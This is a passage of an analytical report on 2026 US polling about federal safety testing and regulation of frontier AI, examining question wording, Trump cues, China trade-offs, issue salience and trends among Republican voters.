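The objection about expertise is strong. Companies know their own models best, and CAISI's budget is too small to hire many people whom the companies also want. More money would help, and the government could pay outside specialists for some of the work. But a law that required testing before the government could do it well would lead to either long delays or superficial checks. A Republican who chose company-led standards for this reason wasn't necessarily naive about the companies.

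Another worry is that officials who decide which models may be released could favor friendly companies, or use the threat of delay to influence what a model tells people about politics. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon leaves less room for this than a general review of harm to families or mental health, because in a general review officials have to decide what counts as harm. AIPI warned respondents about government influence over companies and products, and about two-thirds of Republicans still supported testing and formal review.

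Review could also protect the largest companies from competition. If it cost a developer $10 million, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion a year, but a startup might have to give up. In Verasight's survey, 43% of adults thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were genuine attempts to protect the public.

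Limiting the requirement to the most advanced models would spare most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders. It's also unclear whether the leading companies want review. OpenAI and Anthropic proposed it, but Zuckerberg and Musk reportedly spoke to Trump just before he called off the May order.

The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, yet majorities of both parties favored all five domestic proposals they considered. AIPI didn't mention the objection about competition in its questions on testing, formal review and standards, so the results can't show how well Republican support would withstand it. Voters who distrust both Washington and Big Tech might find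 that objection especially convincing, because it implies that the two would end up helping each other.

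## How question wording and mentions of Trump change the answers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) attributed the testing plan in its poll to Trump and mentioned no objections, and 76% of Republicans supported it. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) named no politicians in its testing question and gave an argument on each side, and 65% of Republicans were in favor. The wording is an obvious possible explanation for the gap, but the two surveys also differed in other ways.

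### Four common wording effects

A *party cue* is a mention of a party or politician that tells respondents which side backs a proposal, such as ARI's statement that President Trump was considering the testing plan. People who have never thought about an issue can use a cue instead of working out the details. A study summarized on the London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2019) found that people tend to follow their party, whichever side it takes, on unfamiliar policies such as the balance between sales and income taxes. They need less guidance on issues like abortion, where they can easily tell which position is conservative.

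Federal testing of AI was closer to the tax example in May 2026. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of legislators, attributes early bipartisan support for AI policy partly to the lack of established party cues. A president's endorsement could strongly influence voters who have few other cues.

A *one-sided question* gives a proposal's benefits but no argument against it. ARI's audit question, for example, mentioned no cost or delay. In experiments in the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that adding "or oppose" to a question made little difference, but adding a counterargument often changed the answers. A *balanced question* therefore needs to include an argument against the proposal, as AIPI's testing question does.

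Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree by default, can produce majorities for opposite views. In an experiment by Schuman and Presser, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and about 57% of another group agreed with the reverse statement. AIPI used the agree/disagree format for three statements about keeping AI under human control, including one that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Each won agreement from 82% or 83% of Republicans, while no policy got more than 77% of Republicans in AIPI's other formats. The format may explain only part of this difference, because an off switch is an easy idea to support.

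*Unequal answer options* give one side more chances to be chosen or describe it more attractively. In ARI's question on drug-style review, two of the three options were forms of mandatory federal oversight and the third was "neither".

### The 11-point gap on testing

| | ARI's testing question | AIPI's testing question |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May 8–10 | June 10–11 |
| Republicans interviewed | 750 | About 339 |
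| Politician named | President Trump | None |
| Arguments given | None | One for, one against |
| Question listed just before it | Fear of terrorists and hostile governments | Opinion of Donald Trump |
| Support | 76% | 65% |
| Oppose | 12% | 18% |
| Not sure | 11% | 17% |

The published margin of error for ARI's survey is 4 points, and the margin for AIPI's Republicans is about 7 after weighting. The margin for the difference between them is

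√( 4² + 7² ) = 8.1 points.

The gap is 11 points, or 12 if one adds ARI's rounded figures for strong and moderate support. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the real gap could be anywhere from about 3 to about 19 points.

Opposition and uncertainty were each about six points higher in AIPI's survey. If the critics' argument caused these differences, it led about as many Republicans to become unsure about testing as to oppose it.

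Events between the two surveys could also explain the difference. Trump called off one order and then signed a voluntary one, which may have made Republicans who follow his lead less supportive of government testing, regardless of how AIPI worded its question.

Question order also complicates the comparison. AIPI's testing question named no politician, but if respondents saw the questions in the listed order, they had just rated Trump and so had him in mind too, though AIPI hadn't told them he was considering the plan. ARI asked about testing right after a question about terrorists and hostile governments, which probably made testing more attractive.

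The samples also differed. ARI's had more college graduates, which probably accounts for a point or two of the difference at most, and the firms recruited respondents from different pools. AIPI also gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, while ARI's topline lists no such adjustment. Someone who clicked the first answer to every question would have counted as a supporter of testing in both surveys, but AIPI would have given that person less weight if the checks caught them.

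Wording probably explains some of the 11 points, but these surveys don't show how many. ARI named Trump and left out the objections in the same question, so the surveys also can't separate the effects of those two changes.

### When the White House is the messenger

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) came closer to isolating the effect of a party cue, because it asked the same people about AI testing with and without a mention of the White House. Among Trump voters, 90% favored the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, as did 79% of Harris voters. Only 5% of Harris voters opposed it, compared with 3% of Trump voters, though IFS had expected Harris voters to be less supportive because the proposal came from the Trump White House. Most of the gap in support came from neutral respondents, who made up about 16% of Harris voters and 7% of Trump voters.

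Its questions about national security and about children and families didn't mention the White House. Trump and Harris voters were equally supportive on these questions, and overall support was 88% for the national security question and 87% for the one about children and families. If both groups were near 88%, Harris voters' support was about nine points higher without the White House label, and Trump voters' support was almost the same.

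This suggests that the label put off some Democrats without attracting many Republicans. The evidence is weak, because 90% support leaves little room for the label to raise it, and evaluating AI for national security isn't quite the same as vetting it for safety. IFS also doesn't publish the full wording of its questions.

Mentioning the White House also made little visible difference to Republicans in AIPI's survey. When AIPI told respondents that "some White House officials" were considering an order on formal safety review, 66% of Republicans supported review, compared with 65% who supported testing in the question that named nobody. Among Democrats, support was 64% on the question that mentioned the White House and 56% on the other, the opposite of what one would expect if they were reacting against Trump. However, unnamed officials are a much weaker cue than the president.

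These results also help explain the large gap between the IFS and AIPI surveys. Among Trump voters, 90% supported the White House's vetting proposal in IFS's survey, while 64% supported formal review in AIPI's. Both surveys mentioned the White House, so that mention is a poor explanation for the 26-point difference. AIPI also warned respondents about red tape and government control over products, while the IFS article describes no such warning. The warnings seem a better explanation, although the samples differed and IFS gave people a neutral option.

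### Three ARI questions built on leaders

ARI told respondents that Trump, speaking on Fox News, had called for "some safeguards" to stop uncontrolled AI agents from undermining the financial system or the economy. Eighty-nine percent of the Republicans agreed with him, including 63% who strongly agreed, and about 5% disagreed. This was the most popular statement or proposal in the survey.

The question linked the position to Trump, used an agree/disagree format and included no counterargument. A Republican who disagreed would be rejecting Trump's position as well as a modest precaution. Agreeing was also easy because "some safeguards" could mean anything from a company's own precautions to federal licensing, and hardly anyone wants uncontrolled agents to undermine the economy.

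ARI attributed both this safeguards statement and the testing plan to Trump, so his name can't explain why the statement did better. More people agreed with the statement (665) than supported the plan (572), presumably because they found a vague aim easier to accept than a specific role for the federal government, or because of the agree/disagree format.

ARI next asked respondents to choose between statements by two Trump officials, telling them that White House officials had offered competing views on overseeing "Big Tech companies" and asking which was closer to their own beliefs. Respondents preferred Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise that "we're going to make sure that things stay safe" to David Sacks's "we've got to let the private sector cook" by 71% to 12%. Another 17% were not sure, the highest share of unsure respondents on any question in the survey.

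Both men had worked for Trump, so party loyalty didn't clearly favor either answer. That makes the question more informative than the one on safeguards, but its wording still favored Bessent. ARI identified him as the current Treasury secretary and Sacks as the "former" AI czar. Bessent's statement is a promise of safety, which is easy to endorse, while Sacks's is slang that gives no reason for leaving companies alone.

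The quotations also come from different times. CIO Dive reported Sacks's remark in 2025, well before Claude Mythos made officials worry about cyberattacks. The remark came from a talk in which he discussed the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and criticized a "doomer cult". Bessent spoke after Mythos, and Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime* includes the sentence before his promise: "There is a very important calculus here between innovation and safety". He also stressed that the United States had to stay ahead of China. ARI's respondents saw only what he said about safety, so his attempt to balance two goals looked like the opposite of Sacks's view.

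The 71% who chose Bessent is not a measure of support for mandatory testing. On the next question, the same number of respondents, 534, chose independent testing required by law, but as few as 318 of the 750 respondents could have given both answers (534 + 534 − 750). Bessent himself did not object to a voluntary approach. FedScoop reports that when Senator Mark Warner questioned him about the June order, he maintained that it differed from an earlier draft only in having a shorter deadline for setting up the vulnerability clearinghouse.

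When a poll quotes named people, the answers reflect opinions of the speaker as well as the statement. In another Institute for Family Studies survey, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. Some of them may have favored the pope's statement only because they preferred him to an investor.

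In its third question of this kind, ARI told respondents that Trump could negotiate in person and "force" China to accept American rules on AI. The rules would keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that America set the global standard. Among Republicans, 77% supported Trump negotiating such an agreement, 9% opposed it and 14% were not sure.

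ARI asked about negotiating with China but described only a successful outcome. It did not tell respondents what China might want in return or what would happen if China refused. Respondents also had to accept or reject several goals together, so a Republican who cared only about nuclear weapons and one who cared only about American leadership would both have answered yes.

AIPI worded its question about international rules much less favorably. It proposed that the United States work with other countries on shared safety standards, and told respondents that critics feared foreign influence over American companies and unrestricted development in China. Among Republicans, 49% supported this and 33% opposed it. The 28-point gap between the two surveys is far too large to be chance, but much of it may come from differences between the policies rather than the wording. A Republican could sensibly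 support imposing American rules on a rival but oppose agreeing on shared ones.

The diplomacy at the time was more modest than ARI described. On May 14, four days after ARI's survey ended, the US and China were discussing AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing. They planned a protocol for best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

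The ARI questions that mentioned Trump did not consistently get more support than the others. Support was 76%, 89% and 77% on the three that named him, compared with 85% for audits, 82% for the statement against self-policing and 81% for the authority to delay a release. The proposals differ too much for this to rule out an effect from his name, and Trump may have stayed on respondents' minds after the second question. But the results count against the idea that the high support in ARI's survey mainly reflects loyalty to him.

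### What experiments show about following Trump

An experiment can isolate the effect of a cue, such as Trump's name, by randomly choosing who sees it. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, so Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could truthfully attach his name to either side and test whether Republicans followed Trump or ideology.

BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, an account from the researchers' university, says Barber and Pope randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three groups and asked them about subjects such as guns, immigration, health care and the minimum wage. The control group heard nothing about Trump's views. Before giving their own opinions, people in the second group learned that Trump had supported a liberal policy, such as a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and those in the third learned that he had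 supported a conservative one.

Many people in both groups moved toward Trump's stated position. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives moved the most. The result for conservatives is the most surprising, because they became more favorable to liberal policies once they heard that Trump supported them.

ARI's survey met several of the conditions for a strong cue. It excluded people who only leaned Republican, its subject was new, and federal testing of private companies' products, like a higher minimum wage, goes against the party's usual preference for less regulation. The experiment therefore gives good reason to suspect that the 76% would have been lower without Trump's name. We can't estimate how much lower from the experiment, because it covered issues that were older and more familiar than AI.

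If a poll mentions that Trump supports AI testing, Republicans might follow his position even when the poll also describes the testing at length. LSE (2020) describes an experiment on nearly 2,500 Americans in early 2018 in which Republicans evaluated a fictitious liberal infrastructure bill. They followed Trump to a substantial degree even when other Republican leaders disagreed with him, and giving them much more detail about the bill made little difference.

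Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, surveyed the same people twice and found that a party leader's position swayed them less on issues they considered important, especially when that position went against the party's usual ideology. Trump's name should therefore matter least to Republicans who already consider AI important.

The White House wanted Congress to block states from regulating AI, and Republicans in Congress tried to add the measure to the annual defense bill. In an Institute for Family Studies poll, Trump voters opposed adding it by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure, so many of them did not support the White House's position.

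Republicans answered differently in Demand Progress's November 2025 survey when the two sides were labeled by party. Demand Progress first asked about blocking state laws without naming a party, and Republicans favored letting states regulate by 47% to 41%. It later presented the dispute over the defense bill as Republicans against Democrats, with an argument from each, and Republicans sided with their own party's argument by 44% to 32%.

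The party labels may have produced that reversal, but the question had also changed. It was now about a military funding bill, and the Republican argument appealed to national security and economic growth. Opinion on state laws was also closely divided, so a shift of a few points could change which side was ahead. Republicans in AIPI's survey favored testing by 47 points (65% to 18%), so a cue would need a much larger effect to reverse that lead.

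No published experiment on AI policy appears to have randomized a mention of Trump or of a party. In October 2025, Politico and the pollster Public First tested party cues in an experiment that didn't involve AI. According to Newsmax (2025), they showed 2,051 adults pairs of hypothetical bills, described only by their measurable effects, such as a change in taxes, and by who supported or opposed them. Trump voters would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill backed by Trump, but only $27 for one backed by Republican lawmakers. Harris voters would support a Trump-backed bill only if it cut their taxes by at least $33.

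The design was meant to separate support for a policy from support for a politician, and it shows how much more Trump's name changed answers than his party's did. It probably exaggerates the effect his name would have in an ordinary poll, because respondents knew almost nothing else about the bills. ARI's respondents at least knew that the plan was to test AI for national security risks.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a *conjoint experiment* on AI policy, in which researchers randomly varied several features of a policy to see which ones made people prefer it. It didn't test party cues. Respondents tended to prefer safety over innovation and public authority over self-regulation by companies. The US approach, which relies on markets and puts innovation first, matched people's preferences least, including in the United States. The public can therefore support government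 oversight without being told that Trump favors it, although this result isn't specific to Republicans.

### The test that would settle it

In a *split-sample test*, a pollster randomly gives different versions of a question to different parts of the same sample. Pollsters routinely do this for small details. In its December 2025 poll, for example, AP-NORC (2025) gave half its respondents the answer options on Trump's performance in reverse order.

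For AI testing, a pollster could use four versions of one question:

| | No arguments | One argument on each side |
|---|---|---|
| **No politician named** | Version A | Version B |
| **Trump named as considering the plan** | Version C | Version D |

Comparing A and B with C and D would show the effect of naming Trump, and comparing A and C with B and D would show the effect of the arguments. Comparing B with D would show whether Trump's name still helps once people have heard an objection. Everyone would answer in the same few days and after the same earlier questions, and random assignment would make the groups alike apart from chance differences.

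The test needs a lot of Republicans because comparing two halves of a sample doubles the margin of error. Each half has a margin about 1.4 times (√2) that of the whole sample, and comparing the halves multiplies it by √2 again. With 750 Republicans and a margin of 4 points, ARI could have measured the effect of Trump's name to within about 8 points. That is no more precise than comparing the ARI and AIPI polls, but it would have avoided their differences in date, sample and question order. AP-NORC's December poll had 415 Republicans and leaners and a margin of 6.2 points, so a test on that group would have a margin of about 12 points and could easily miss an 11-point effect. Measuring the effect to within 4 points would take about 3,000 Republicans, interviewed the way ARI did.

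A fifth version could tell respondents that Trump opposes required testing. This would be more useful now than in May, because he has called a "strong and smart" president the only guardrail AI needs. If Republicans still supported required testing, it would be hard to argue that they were only following him.

### AIPI's eight questions on oversight

The AI Policy Institute's eight questions on federal oversight give the broadest view of how support varies by question. Support among all voters ranged from 59% to 78%.

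| Oversight option | Format | All voters | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, not no regulation | Choice | 78% | 77% |
| Bill requiring safety tests | Support or oppose | 71% | 72% |
| Focus on safety review, not AI opportunity | Choice | 69% | 62% |
| Drug-style review, not light-touch oversight | Choice | 68% | 64% |
| Required, not voluntary, review | Choice | 65% | 62% |
| Formal safety review | Support or oppose | 65% | 66% |
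| Government-led, not company-led, standards | Choice | 62% | 61% |
| Government safety testing | Support or oppose | 59% | 65% |

These are eight different proposals, so wording alone can't explain the range. AIPI says that it used split-sample experiments for several topics and that the range reflects them. But its toplines list a smaller sample size for other questions that only some respondents answered, and they don't for these eight. Every respondent seems to have answered all eight, so earlier questions could have influenced answers to later ones.

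The results show no sign that AIPI got its majorities by picking a favorable question format. Among all voters, support averaged 68% on the five questions that offered a choice of options and 65% on the three support-or-oppose questions. Among Republicans, the averages were 65% and 68%. The content of the options seems to have mattered more than the format. Support for guardrails was highest when the alternative was no rules for developers, and support for oversight was lower when the alternative was voluntary review or company-led standards.

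AIPI wrote all of these questions, and an opponent of regulation could surely write one that got a lower number. It might mention a delayed medical breakthrough, for instance, or officials using a safety review to punish a company they disliked. But the wordings AIPI tried changed only the size of the Republican majority and never reversed it. The lowest Republican result was 61% for government-led standards, which would still be a majority if every undecided Republican had sided with the companies.

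## Trade-offs with China and innovation, and how much the issue matters

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) warned respondents that testing might slow American development, but they could support testing despite that warning without deciding what they would give up for it. Most people support cleaning up a polluted river, but fewer do once they hear that water bills will rise, and fewer still would choose a mayor because of it. Republican support for AI safeguards could shrink in the same way, first when pollsters specify a trade-off and again when voters choose between candidates.

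### Questions that set safety against speed

In its May poll, Politico asked Trump voters whether to prioritize making AI safe and well regulated, even if China then developed it faster, or developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. MAGA Trump voters split evenly, 42% to 42%. Among other Trump voters, 54% chose safety, so at most 46% chose speed.

If 55% of Trump voters were MAGA, as in Politico's survey the previous November, about 47% of all Trump voters chose safety (0.55 × 42 + 0.45 × 54) and at most 44% chose speed, a lead of at least three points for safety.

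Much larger majorities of Republicans favor safety when the question leaves out China. In May, Fox News asked whether AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation. Balara reports that 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats chose protecting the public. In AIPI's September survey, *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans put safety first, 18% put innovation first and 10% were not sure. Neither question mentioned a drawback to choosing safety, and someone who wanted companies to test their models voluntarily could have chosen it in both.

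A March survey of 1,000 registered voters for Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict regulations that might allow a country like China to lead. Among Republicans, 48% said limited regulation was riskier, compared with 42% of Democrats. Of all voters surveyed, 43% said the same, 33% said strict regulation was riskier and 23% were not sure.

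| Poll (2026) | Group | Chose caution | Chose speed | Stated cost of caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | Republicans | 77% | At most 23% | None |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Republicans | 73% | 18% | None |
| AIPI, June | Republicans | 62% | 23% | Perhaps losing ground to foreign competitors |
| Politico, May | Non-MAGA Trump voters | 54% | At most 46% | China develops AI faster |
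| Napolitan News Service, March | Republicans | 48% | Fewer than 48% | China might lead |
| Politico, May | MAGA Trump voters | 42% | 42% | China develops AI faster |

The questions differ in other ways too, but the pattern is fairly clear. A large majority favors caution when it has no downside, but that majority shrinks or disappears when caution might mean the United States loses its lead.

### Why China narrows the majority

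Slower development by itself doesn't seem to bother Republicans much. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% of them wanted to keep safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly. Politico found Trump voters split 42% to 42% on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and those who think the risks are greater may not see a delay as a sacrifice.

Falling behind China would be a loss for the country rather than for a few companies, and weighing that risk against AI safeguards means weighing one national security concern against another. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans thought it important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. Poll questions about competition with China therefore involve a goal that more Republicans than Democrats consider important.

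Voters can still favor caution by a wide margin when a question mentions China. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage potential risks to the country, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach. Balara reports that Republicans favored speed more than Democrats did, but that majorities in all groups wanted caution.

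The Fox question presented China as a reason to hurry but didn't indicate that a careful country would fall behind, so respondents could choose caution and still assume that the United States would keep its lead. Politico's question ruled out that assumption, which is probably the main reason its result was closer. The comparison is loose because the eight in ten were voters of all parties.

Politico's wording may also have worked as a party cue. Trump often talks about beating China, so the option to develop AI quickly for that purpose sounds like his position, and MAGA voters are the most likely to recognize it. They may also care more about the competition. Fear that the country is already losing is a less likely explanation for their greater reluctance to risk the lead, since 55% of MAGA Trump voters thought the administration had done enough to ensure American leadership in AI, compared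 with 43% of other Trump voters.

China can also be an argument for safeguards. When ARI (2026) described Trump making China accept American rules on AI, 77% of Republicans liked the idea. In that scenario both countries would follow the same rules, which removes the trade-off. An ordinary agreement might be less popular, because about six in ten Republicans in the May Fox News poll wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation rather than coordinate with other countries.

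### The case for speed

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) notes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have all argued that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead. Trump has said that the country "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". In July he told an audience in Washington that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win. Period", according to the South China Morning Post. The White House has warned of catastrophic risks if a rival dominates the global AI market.

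The strongest version of this argument is about safety as well as prosperity. American rules bind American companies but not Chinese ones. If testing delays American companies for long enough, the Chinese government will have the most capable systems, and the United States will face the same dangers with less power to respond. Someone could accept every warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons and still conclude that the safest course is to stay ahead.

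The argument is a serious objection to a pause of a year or two, but a much weaker one to a test that takes a few weeks, unless the American lead is very small. A test might protect that lead by finding a weakness that would let a foreign government misuse the model. Politico's respondents had to choose between safe, well-regulated AI and the fastest possible development, so neither answer fit a Republican who would accept a month's delay but not a year's.

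The argument clearly appeals to many Republicans, since it turns a large majority for safety into a tie among Trump's most committed supporters, though even they didn't favor speed. Politico's option for speed also required accepting fewer safeguards, which some people who badly want to beat China may not be willing to do.

Among all voters, the results depend on how much they have to give up. Swartz describes an April Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it meant ceding the lead to China. In a September Politico poll, the public was split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Yet 63% of all respondents saw a real possibility that AI could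 destroy humanity. Slowing down is a bigger concession than stricter rules, which might explain why the second result was closer.

Many people want both AI safety and a lead over China when a poll doesn't make them choose. In Quinnipiac's September survey of adults, 81% thought safety should come before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. At least 50% must have held both views (81 + 69 − 100 = 50). Claims Journal notes that it's unclear how respondents would rank competition with China against safety.

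### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

People who accept a safeguard's trade-offs may still not base their vote on it. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) found that in May, only 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts named AI as the most important issue for Congress, while 15% named government corruption. Even if everyone in that 1% were a Republican, at most about one in 20 Republicans would have named AI. The Republican polling firm Cygnal (2026) found that immigration was still Republicans' top issue that month, at 27%, while the share naming inflation had risen six points since March.

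People rate AI as far more important when they consider it on its own than when they compare it with other issues. Fox News found in May that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% in a survey for the Rainey Center said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

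These results are compatible, because a voter can call many issues urgent but can name only one as the most important. Polls may also count some concern about AI under other issues. A Republican who fears losing a job to AI, or blames a data center for a higher electricity bill, might well answer "the economy" or "inflation". The 1% is therefore a reasonable measure of how many people put AI ahead of every other issue, but not of how many worry about it.

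Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) came closer to asking about votes. It found that 71% of registered voters, five weeks before the midterm elections, preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. That total is consistent with very different levels of Republican support. If a third of voters are Republicans, it could combine about 53% of Republicans with 80% of everyone else, or about 33% of Republicans with 90% of everyone else.

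Voters can also prefer a candidate's position on AI without choosing the candidate because of it. A Republican who wants guardrails would rarely vote for a Democrat to get them, because the parties are so far apart on immigration and taxes. The preference could matter more in a Republican primary, where the candidates agree on most other issues.

Voters also have not settled on one party as the better choice on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on the issue. Later that month, Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. An October survey of adults by Ipsos (2026) for ABC News and The Washington Post offered "neither" as an answer, and 49% chose it, while 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans. More people chose "neither" on AI than on any of the other 12 issues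 in the survey. Much of either party's apparent lead may come from people who have to choose a party.

### The November elections

Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, said that AI ranked last in the firm's post-election polling on what drove people's votes, with 1% naming it. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mills (2026) reports both results in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. They cover voters of all parties, but they show the same gap between wanting action and voting for it.

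Voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned about the economy, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026). Before the election, Claims Journal described AI as a key issue in the midterms, partly because of data centers and possible job losses. That may have been true of some local campaigns, but the later polling gives little sign that AI decided many votes for Congress.

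Data centers were different because voters could decide on them directly. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests on November 3. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said Democrats and Republicans voted similarly in the places that passed restrictions. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their own communities.

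A ballot measure lets a Republican vote against a data center and for every Republican candidate on the same day, which may be why concern about AI showed up in ballot measures but hardly at all in the choice of candidates. The results are weaker evidence of views on testing or audits, because a data center can raise electricity bills and use a lot of water whether or not anyone has tested the models running in it, and someone could oppose one without caring about bioweapons.

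When few voters choose candidates because of AI, organized groups have more room to influence those candidates. Leading the Future, a political network supported by technology investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. A candidate who took its help and opposed strict rules could disagree with most Republican voters on AI and still lose few of their votes.

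### Republican ratings of Trump on AI

In AIPI's September survey, 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 18% disapproved. When asked what he prioritized, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. Republicans themselves favored prioritizing safety over innovation, by 73% to 18%.

At least 15% of Republicans put safety first themselves but thought Trump put innovation first (73 + 42 − 100). At least 24% thought he put innovation first but did not disapprove of his handling of AI (42 − 18), and at least 55% put safety first and did not disapprove (73 − 18).

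Republicans do fault Trump on other issues, which complicates the obvious explanation of loyalty to him. In a Reuters survey on November 6–9, Ipsos (2026) found that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance overall, the same share as in AIPI's survey. But 48% disapproved of his handling of inflation, while 46% approved, and 31% disapproved of his handling of Iran.

The surveys differ most in how many Republicans had no opinion. Only 5% answered "don't know" on inflation, while 42% were unsure about AI policy in AIPI's survey. People see prices every week, but few would notice whether a federal office had tested a model before its release. The two surveys used different samples and came almost two months apart, but a gap that large suggests many Republicans hadn't connected their wish for safety with anything Trump had done.

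Others may have known Trump's policy and liked it. A voter can put safety first and still think the voluntary June order was enough, or trust Trump to step in if something goes wrong. The September accord, which came two weeks after AIPI's interviews, could have reassured some doubters or given them something specific to dislike.

A Reuters/Ipsos survey in November found that 26% of registered voters approved of Trump's handling of AI and 56% disapproved, according to EconoTimes. AIPI's September figures for all voters were 19% and 52%. Fewer people were undecided in November, though that may reflect how the pollsters asked the question. If Republican approval were higher than AIPI's 40% in the same proportion as overall approval, it would have been about 55% (40 × 26 ÷ 19). This is only a rough guess, but even 55% would be well below Trump's overall rating among Republicans.

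Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters thought both the Trump administration and Congress were taking the risks of AI too lightly, and most wanted new regulations. A Republican who shares that view can want stricter rules and blame Congress for not passing them.

For now, Trump could therefore back required testing without upsetting most Republicans, and so far he has refused it without losing many of them. That could change if voters trace a serious incident to an untested model, because the 42% who were unsure would then have a reason to form an opinion.

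## How stable the findings are over time and between pollsters

A single survey can mislead because of an unlucky sample, an unrepresentative panel or a passing mood. A pollster could detect an unlucky sample by asking a new one the same question, and can see whether people have changed their minds by asking them again. When another pollster asks a similar question, its different panel and wording can reveal a fault that the first pollster would repeat every time.

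The evidence on Republicans and AI includes some of all three, but little of it concerns frontier models.

### Maryland's surveys from 2024 to 2026

The longest series comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Its questions are about decision-making AI rather than frontier models, but the answers show how stable Republicans' views on government inspection of AI have been over two years.

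| | February 2024 | July–August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans for a government test before use | 76% | 84% | 78% |
| Democrats for the test | 88% | 81% | 82% |
| Republicans for government audits of programs in use | 74% | 82% | 73% |
| Democrats for the audits | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| Sample | 3,610 registered voters | 1,202 adults | 2,509 adults |
| Briefing and arguments first | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |

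Over the two years, Republican support for both national security testing and third-party audits rose by eight points and then fell back to almost exactly where it started. If about four in ten respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for a change between two of these surveys is roughly four points, or five to six after allowing for weighting. Both rises and the drop on audits were larger than that, while the drop on testing was borderline.

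However, the program also switched from registered voters to adults after 2024 and used different online panels. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Trump during the other two. The change of president may matter, because Republicans did not become keener on regulation in general. The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 67% of them wanted companies to tell the government on request how they had trained their programs, and this rose to 77% by 2025. Republican support stayed at 83% both for labeling AI-generated fake videos and for banning them from campaign advertisements.

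Republican support rose for the three proposals that let officials inspect companies' products, but not for rules about fake videos. Republicans may have been more comfortable with inspections by an administration of their own party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) is consistent with this explanation, since it found that by February 2026 Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively. But Trump was still president when Republican support for tests and audits fell back, so his presidency can't explain the whole pattern.

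The 2024 survey suggests that most Republicans would accept federal oversight under a Democratic president. With Biden in office, 76% favored the test and 68% favored a new federal AI agency. Support for an agency was higher under Trump, at 79% in 2026.

### Hearing the case against regulation

In 2024 and 2025 the Program for Public Consultation briefed people on the issue and had them judge arguments from both sides before asking for a decision. Its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full questionnaire. Respondents read five arguments for the test and five against it, alternating between the two sides, and rated how convincing each was.

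All five objections convinced most Republicans:

| Argument against the test | Republicans who found it convincing |
|---|---|
| Federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and could build in their own bias | 73% |
| The private sector can deal with the risks faster | 69% |
| Existing law already makes companies liable for harm | 66% |
| Companies have no interest in harming their customers | 66% |
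| Acting before there is evidence of a problem would hurt innovation | 65% |

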